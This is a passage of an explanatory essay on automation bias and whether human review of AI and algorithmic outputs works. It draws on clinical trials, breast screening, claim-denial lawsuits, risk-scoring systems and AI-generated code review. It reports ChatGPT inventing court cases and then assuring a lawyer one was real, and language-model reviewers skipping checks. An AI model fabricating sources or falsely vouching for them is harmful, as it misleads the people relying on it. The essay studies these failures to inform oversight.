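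*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's prediction. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells.

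In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, a participant who had been right without AI switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's wrong prediction. In another 29, a correct prediction led a participant to fix a mistake. AI still reduced the mean error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the model was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the Wharton figure of 73.2%.

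Time pressure left the frequency of these harmful switches unchanged, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The estimates in question were further from the truth under pressure, by 27.8 points on average instead of 19.4. With 19 cases on each side and a wide spread, that difference could be chance. Participants did lean more on the model when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues describe this kind of reliance as a weighted average:

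final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × system's estimate.

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight *w* is 0.5, and the answer crosses the 25% threshold. A related measure of reliance, also on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it.

Moving towards the system in this way can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. Earlier research treats a weight of about 0.5 as generally rational. But participants also moved towards bad predictions, though not as far as towards good ones. Those with more professional experience tended to rely on the system less.

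Nobody in the study repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway. People often give different answers when they look at the same difficult image twice. The ten-second countdown is also an artificial source of pressure. In a hospital, time pressure usually comes from the number of cases or from the time managers allow for each one.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

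The more accurate a system is, the more checking its output looks like wasted work to the operator, even though each check still protects whoever the output concerns. If a check takes three minutes and the system is wrong one time in five, the operator spends 15 minutes on average for each error found. If the system is wrong one time in a hundred, the operator spends five hours.

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a target among other objects, as a baggage screener does. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They gave up sooner when targets were rare because they usually found nothing. When a system rarely makes mistakes, its operator also has few chances to learn what they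 look like.

Steady performance makes operators more likely to accept wrong output. In a 1993 flight simulation, participants missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Operators may therefore stop checking a system that works well every day.

Most experiments on automation bias cannot test people on a system that is nearly always right, because researchers need many errors to measure how often a few dozen participants miss them. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations given to one group of physicians were wrong, and the Wharton chatbot was wrong about half of the time. Frequent errors give participants a chance to become suspicious, so these experiments could understate how often people miss errors when errors are rare.

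One trial of a model with a much lower error rate gave a more reassuring result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model gave pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, but only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is equivalent to one in ten of the model's errors, so pathologists do not always accept wrong predictions when they are rare. These pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, an advantage many operators lack. The trial also doesn't show how they would behave after a year of mostly correct predictions.

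### Fluent text and invented court cases

An operator can sometimes spot a bad output because it looks bad. This is harder with language models, because they can write a false statement as smoothly as a true one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that the fluent explanations they give with their answers make the answers seem more credible.

The best-documented examples come from lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, his lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. When the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

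In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted fake cases generated by ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers, said he had not believed the website could invent cases. He had used it partly because his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal decisions. His trust in the tool and the difficulty of checking its output reinforced each other.

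Lawyers continued to file false citations after the case. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, and by the end of 2025 it contained more than 500. The total is a poor measure of how often lawyers file false citations, because it includes only those that somebody caught.

Readers normally take a precise citation as a sign that the writer has looked up the source. A language model can produce a legal case's name, court, date and page number in seconds without looking anything up. Checking takes much longer, because a reader has to find each case and, if it exists, read enough of it to see whether it supports the argument. An invented case is easier to detect than a real one that doesn't support the argument, because a search for it finds nothing.

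A wrong answer can be harder to catch when it cites a real source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

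Physicians were more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the assistant, but abandoned it in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The same judgement helped them when the assistant was right. They adopted its correction 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time when none did.

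Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians' reliance was discriminating, which is a fair reading of these results. The physicians looked at the evidence, but it sometimes misled them. However, the study cannot show that the citations changed their minds, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and one who already found the answer persuasive may have been quicker to see support for it. Other kinds of explanation do not reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

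### Who defers, and to what

Some people reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) looked for both algorithm aversion and automation bias in a national-security setting. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task and offered them help from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most.

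Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make some operators more likely to over-rely on it. But their survey compared different people at one point in time, so it does not show that one person's reliance would change in the same way as they learned more about AI. The participants were also members of the public, without a military analyst's training and procedures.

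The strongest evidence against the idea that people generally defer to algorithms comes from public administration. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to compare how readily people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. In the first, with 605 participants, they found no evidence of automation bias.

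This result is compatible with the Wharton experiments. Shaw and Nave measured whether people follow a wrong chatbot, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured whether people trust an algorithm more than a person. Someone who accepts bad advice from any confident source would show a large effect in the first kind of experiment and none in the second.

The second Dutch experiment, with 904 participants, tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches what one already believes. Participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They also showed no automation bias, but unlike the participants in the second experiment, they showed no selective adherence.

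Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment came soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but they had no measurements from before the scandal to test it. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from the second experiment and not from officials. If officials do adhere selectively in ordinary times, human review would be weakest against a biased system, because reviewers would tend to question outputs that surprised them and approve those that confirmed a prejudice.

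## Does a human check make the combined system better?

Operators correct some of a model's mistakes, adopt others, and sometimes add their own. Whether a human check helps depends on how the person's errors overlap with the model's, which can't be determined from their separate test scores. It also depends on the comparison, since a person with a model might do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three standards for human oversight. From least to most demanding, they are that a person takes over when the system fails, that a person catches its errors, and that the pair achieves *synergy*, meaning it outperforms both the person alone and the model alone.

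### When both miss the same cases

Suppose 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition that shows on a scan. A model misses 100 of them, and a doctor working alone would miss 200. The hospital acts if either one flags a patient, so it misses only the patients whom both miss.

If the errors are independent, the doctor misses a fifth of the model's 100 misses, just as she would miss a fifth of any other group. The hospital then overlooks 20 patients, or 2%. But a scan that defeats the model may be faint or blurred, and the doctor may struggle with it too. If she misses 60 of the 100, the hospital overlooks 6%. In general,

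share both miss = share the model misses × share of those misses that the person also misses.

The doctor's overall record is the same in both cases, because in the second she misses only 140 of the 900 patients the model caught. A hospital that tests the doctor and the model separately therefore can't tell whether it will overlook 2% or 6%. It has to test both on the same scans and count the patients they both miss. At worst, the doctor misses all 100 and the hospital overlooks as many patients as it would with the model alone. She may still add false alarms. If she and the model each wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients, independently of each other, the hospital will call back nearly 10% of them.

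Many institutions use a different rule and act only if the model flags a case and a person agrees. Baltimore County designed its school gun alerts this way. The rule reduces false alarms, but it misses every case that either the model or the person misses. That would be 280 of the 1,000 patients if the errors are independent, or 240 in the example with 60 shared misses. A reviewer who sees only alerts also can't catch a danger that didn't trigger one, such as the pistol at Antioch High School.

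### How a better model can leave more errors

These calculations treat the doctor's attention as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they expect to find fewer errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 3% of cases. If the institution then buys a model that is wrong in only 5% of cases, and the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of its errors, uncaught errors rise to 3.5% of cases. The new model would reduce uncaught errors only if the reviewer still caught more than 40% of its errors.

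*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses an economic model to explain why a reviewer might put in less effort. In the model, an employer can let either a worker or an AI system make a decision. The AI's choice may be closer to what the employer wants, but the employer may also need the worker to put effort into finding out which option is best. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to give the worker the final say, invest less in the AI's reliability, and adopt an AI that may be biased.

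A simple example shows why a reviewer might stop checking as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose each check takes effort she values at £1 and finds 70% of errors, and each error that gets through costs her £20 in lost bonus. When the model is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves her 10% × 70% × £20 = £1.40 on average, so she makes it. When the model is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves her 70p, which is less than the £1 of effort, so she stops. The calculation leaves out the patient or claimant, who may lose far more than £20. If the institution wants her to keep checking, it has to make checks easier or give her more reason to care about errors.

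Engineers see a similar problem when one computer system depends on another. Bellotti (2021) writes in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* that Google started deliberately triggering errors in its internal services. Many of its costliest outages had happened because design teams assumed those services were perfect and did not plan for failures.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the effort theory on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 résumés. A random subset of the recruiters received algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. According to the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgements with real scores.

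Recruiters given the better AI did worse than those given the poorer one, according to Big Think. They spent less time and effort on each résumé and didn't improve over time, while those with the poorer AI got better at working with it. This fits the effort model well, but the study is a working paper and the recruiters were not filling real vacancies.

The result does not mean that employers should buy worse software. Collins is right to ask, in the full title of the commentary, whether it is better for the human to be asleep at the wheel. A recruiter who copied every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the AI alone, and an employer needs to know how well that is before deciding that an attentive recruiter with a poorer system is the better choice.

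### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper converted the resulting 370 comparisons to *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation so that results from different scales can be compared.

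People working with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the measures the experiments used, an institution would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two. That is a demanding comparison, because an institution may not know which is stronger until it has tested both.

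The results varied widely around that average. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
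| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. If the errors were independent, either the person or the AI would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Combining their answers could therefore have improved accuracy on both tasks, but people chose well enough between their own answer and the AI's to achieve most of that improvement only on the birds.

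If this pattern holds for newer models, adding a person will lower average accuracy on more and more tasks as the models improve. The experiments can't confirm that, because they all came out by mid-2023.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where participants chose from fixed options, and gained 0.19 when participants created something, such as text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Flags and risk scores generally lead to decisions, the kind of task where combinations did worse. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference on average.

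In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between people and the AI in advance. These averaged a gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work this way helps.

Most of these experiments also scored all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that an institution might reasonably accept somewhat lower average accuracy if keeping a person in the process prevents rare but very harmful errors. This is probably the best reason for human review in a hospital or an army, but it requires evidence that reviewers catch those errors even though they are rare.

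### Radiologists and judges

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had about 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions alone were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing them did not consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

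The radiologists made two mistakes in combining the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as more independent than they were. Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50% before anyone looks at the scan, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would each, alone, raise the odds to 4 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but if both rest on the same shadow in the image, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

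Judges may depart from a model's advice for reasons that are not part of the model. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, though judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as high-risk. This leniency looks like a mistake if the only aim is to predict reoffending, but not if the judge believes that young people are less to blame for what they do.

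Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of risk scores for pretrial release decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that giving the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on the later behaviour of the people arrested. A further analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), found that the scores did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

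The effect of a human check is hard to measure in courts, because researchers can see whether a released person reoffends but not what a detained person would have done. It is easier to measure in breast screening, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious finding was cancer, and cancers that screening missed often come to light later.

### The Swedish screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one that used the AI system Transpara. The women attended screening in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

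Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the image first and turn the marks on at the end. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported how the cancers were distributed across the risk scores among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

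| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection and workload results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the outcomes after two years, including *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram was read as normal.

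| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The evidence that it reduces interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

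The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet after two years the totals were 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the gap may be chance. The rest would be cancers that the standard procedure would have found at a later screening, where earlier detection may help, or cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up can't separate these explanations. Reassuringly, each group had three of the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless.

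### Why the division of labour worked

MASAI used the AI mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. A second reader adds fairly little on average. A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Most of the images a second reader checks almost certainly show no cancer. The trial dropped the second reading for mammograms the AI scored from 1 to 9, which saved nearly half of the reading work, and kept two readers for the remaining group, which had most of the cancers.

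Radiologists also learned from the score how likely they were to find something. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the bias this creates. They expected radiologists to suspect cancer more readily in high-risk images, which would reduce misses, and less readily in low-risk ones, which would reduce false alarms. This is risky for the low-risk group, because a cancer that the AI has scored too low goes to a single radiologist who expects to find nothing. The interval cancer results matter so much because they would reveal such misses.

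The marks could also have drawn radiologists towards the AI's conclusion, but reading the image first gave them a judgement of their own to compare with the marks. They were also willing to disagree with the system. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Their experience may have helped, as 14 of the 16 radiologists had read mammograms for more than five years.

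The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows an improvement over two radiologists but not synergy. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, did test the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and that the AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. It's therefore unclear how much of MASAI's gain in detection came from the radiologists. They clearly limited recalls, since they recalled only 1,110 women in the whole AI group, although 3,800 had the highest risk score.

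The AI group's advantage in detection grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the system and trusted it more as they learned the results of their recalls. Lång and colleagues had already warned that evidence of safety could eventually lead to over-reliance. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that to start, they mainly need to add the software to existing IT systems. But a region that showed the marks from the outset, or let beginners read alone, would be using a procedure that MASAI did not test.

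## How does human review become a formality?

The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial could judge each image for themselves and disagree with the AI. An institution can take that freedom away in practice while still requiring a person to approve every output. Review then becomes a formality, even when staff are careful and respond sensibly to their workload, their targets and the likely consequences of disagreeing with the system.

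### When it pays to override

Suppose an operator has to accept or override an output. Let *p* be the probability, in her judgement, that the output is wrong. *F* is the cost to her personally of following a wrong output, *V* is the cost of overriding a right one, and *D* is the cost of documenting an override, such as writing a justification or persuading a supervisor. If she follows the output, her expected cost is *pF*. If she overrides it, she pays *D* in any event and *V* if the output was right, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*V* + *D*. Overriding therefore pays only if

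*p* > (*V* + *D*) ÷ (*V* + *F*).

If wrongly accepting an output and wrongly overriding it are equally bad for a reviewer, and overriding requires no paperwork, she should override whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. But blame is often unequal, because a reviewer who followed the system can say that she did what it recommended, while one who overrode it has to defend her own judgement.

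| *V* | *F* | *D* | Overriding pays only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |

In the second row, an operator who is 80% sure that the output is wrong is still better off approving it. In the fourth, the paperwork is as bad for her as the blame for following a wrong output, so she gains nothing by overriding even when she is certain it is wrong. Institutions have good reasons to record overrides, but they usually don't require the same paperwork for following the output. If the operator had to give a reason for either choice, *D* would appear on both sides and cancel out.

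Time pressure limits how far an operator can update *p*, her probability that a particular output is wrong. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and she has no time to look, *p* stays at 10%. To raise it to 90%, she would need evidence 81 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right, and she will seldom find that in a few seconds with a summary screen.

*p* also depends on what the institution tells staff about the system's accuracy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts with a 30% error rate. All 40 reviews included at least one lookup when the reviewers knew the true rate, but 29 of 40 included none when the instructions gave it as 3%. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs in the second group and none in the first. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the experiment is weak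 evidence about employees.

The rule counts only the consequences for the operator. Many operators also care about the patient or claimant, which raises *F* and makes them more willing to override. The rule can show that an institution has made disagreement burdensome, but not that a particular reviewer gave in for that reason.

### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses software called PxDx to check whether it covers a treatment for a given diagnosis. A company doctor then signs the denials. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

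Patients sued in California the same year. According to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023), they allege that doctors deny claims in batches, and they cite the 1.2 seconds as evidence that nobody does the individual assessments state law requires. If that is right, a doctor who signs a batch may not have looked at most of the claims in it, so the average may overstate the time spent on most claims. By comparison, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender.

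Cigna calls the lawsuit baseless and says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The speed of the reviews doesn't show that the denials were wrong, because comparing two codes takes little clinical judgement and a computer may do it more reliably than a tired doctor. But if so, the doctor's signature adds almost nothing to the computer's decision, and the dispute is about whether the law required the doctor to do more. Appeals might not expose mistakes. The complaint, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

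No court has decided whether the PxDx reviews were lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but found that the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded their claims for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to sue over PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, names two remaining plaintiffs, who have not yet asked the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. Under the existing schedule, the trial is set for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

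### A staff target based on the algorithm

A reviewer who has enough time may still have reason to agree with the software. UnitedHealth Group owns the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide older Americans' government-funded health benefits. It also owns naviHealth, whose software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital.

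The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. STAT based this on internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If the goal applied to each stay, a 20-day projection would leave less than five hours' leeway. If it applied to an average across many patients, staff could make individual exceptions, but an employee who extended one patient's stay would have to offset it with a shorter stay for another. Either way, staff would meet the goal by matching the algorithm's estimate, whether or not the estimate was right.

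The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their complaint, citing STAT, says the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the model's projections, whether or not patients needed more care, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If so, *V* in the override rule would be very large. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide.

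These are still allegations. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) still describes the case as a "putative" class action, meaning the court has not yet approved the class. In September the judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the docket of *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026).

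There is an official finding about naviHealth's denials, though it doesn't concern the algorithm. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports these results:

| | Result |
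|---|---|
| Requests denied, all insurers | 12% |
| Requests denied by naviHealth | 14% |
| Requests denied by insurers themselves | 11% |
| Requests denied by other contractors | 9% |
| Denials that patients or providers appealed | 18% |
| Appealed denials overturned, all insurers | 95% |
| Appealed naviHealth denials overturned | 97% |

Given the appeal and overturn rates, insurers reversed about 17% of all their denials. The share of denials that were wrong could be much higher, because 82% were never appealed. It is probably below 95%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include documents that the first reviewer lacked. The figures support the inspector general's concern about the quality of first reviews. They can't show that nH Predict caused the problem, because the report doesn't mention it and covers admissions, whereas the lawsuit is largely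 about payment for continuing care. naviHealth's overturn rate was also close to everyone else's.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Software scored each person on their personal details and interview answers. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

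A system that is almost always right would have a low override rate, so the rate has to be compared with the system's error rate. If the Polish software put 1% of people in the wrong profile, clerks could have corrected at most 58% of its mistakes. If it put 10% in the wrong profile, they corrected at most 5.8%. Nobody measured the error rate, but it seems unlikely that a short questionnaire sorted more than 99% of people correctly. The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence, since they could affect the result by how they recorded a person's answers.

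Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set out in a regulation, instead of a statute, which personal data the system could use. The Tribunal did not find that the clerks' review was inadequate. The government abolished the system in 2019.

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and a formula assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she receives. In the original system, officers could raise the level but not lower it. They kept the computer's level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish research organisation. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been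 rated negligible or low risk.

Such cases are a reason to examine the scores, but they don't show how well the formula worked. Most women in the system had low scores, so many of the victims can come from that group even if each woman in it faces less danger than those with higher scores. To judge the officers' review, we would also need to know how often they had information that should have led them to raise the risk level.

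Unequal blame does not easily explain the Spanish figure. An officer who needlessly raises the risk level wastes some police time, while one who leaves it low may be blamed for a woman's death. This resembles the last row of the override table, where even a 10% chance of error justifies an override. Yet officers raised the level in only about one case in 20. They may have agreed with the formula, known little beyond what the questionnaire asked, or worked at stations that could not protect more women. The override rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

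Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in January 2025. It removed the lowest risk level, so every woman whose case enters the system is now rated at least low risk. This changes the computer's ratings themselves, so it helps even if officers rarely override them.

### More code than people can review

Review can also decline when the volume of work grows faster than the number of reviewers. At software companies, a programmer normally submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. AI tools help programmers write changes much faster, but they don't necessarily help colleagues review them any faster.

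*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

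The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a review with a written comment, which He and colleagues call substantive, fell from 39% to 21%, while people still approved about half without comment. Automated AI review rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests. These percentages don't show how the amounts changed, so the table gives approximate amounts for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

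| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore did more substantive review than before, but the amount of code that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of code reviewed fell because of the total load, and reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-written code more leniently. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to receive human review as the others. After the mandate, they also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

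It is less clear that this harmed the product. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss many defects and problems that take longer to appear. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and an unusually strong push to use them, so its experience may not be typical.

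Some code may not need human review, but an institution needs evidence of this before skipping it. *Counting the Bandages* suggests auditing about 3 ÷ *q* outputs of a given kind, where *q* is the highest error rate acceptable without review, and skipping review only if the audit finds no errors. If the acceptable error rate is 1%, the institution would need to audit about 300 outputs and find no errors in them.

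### The Amazon outages

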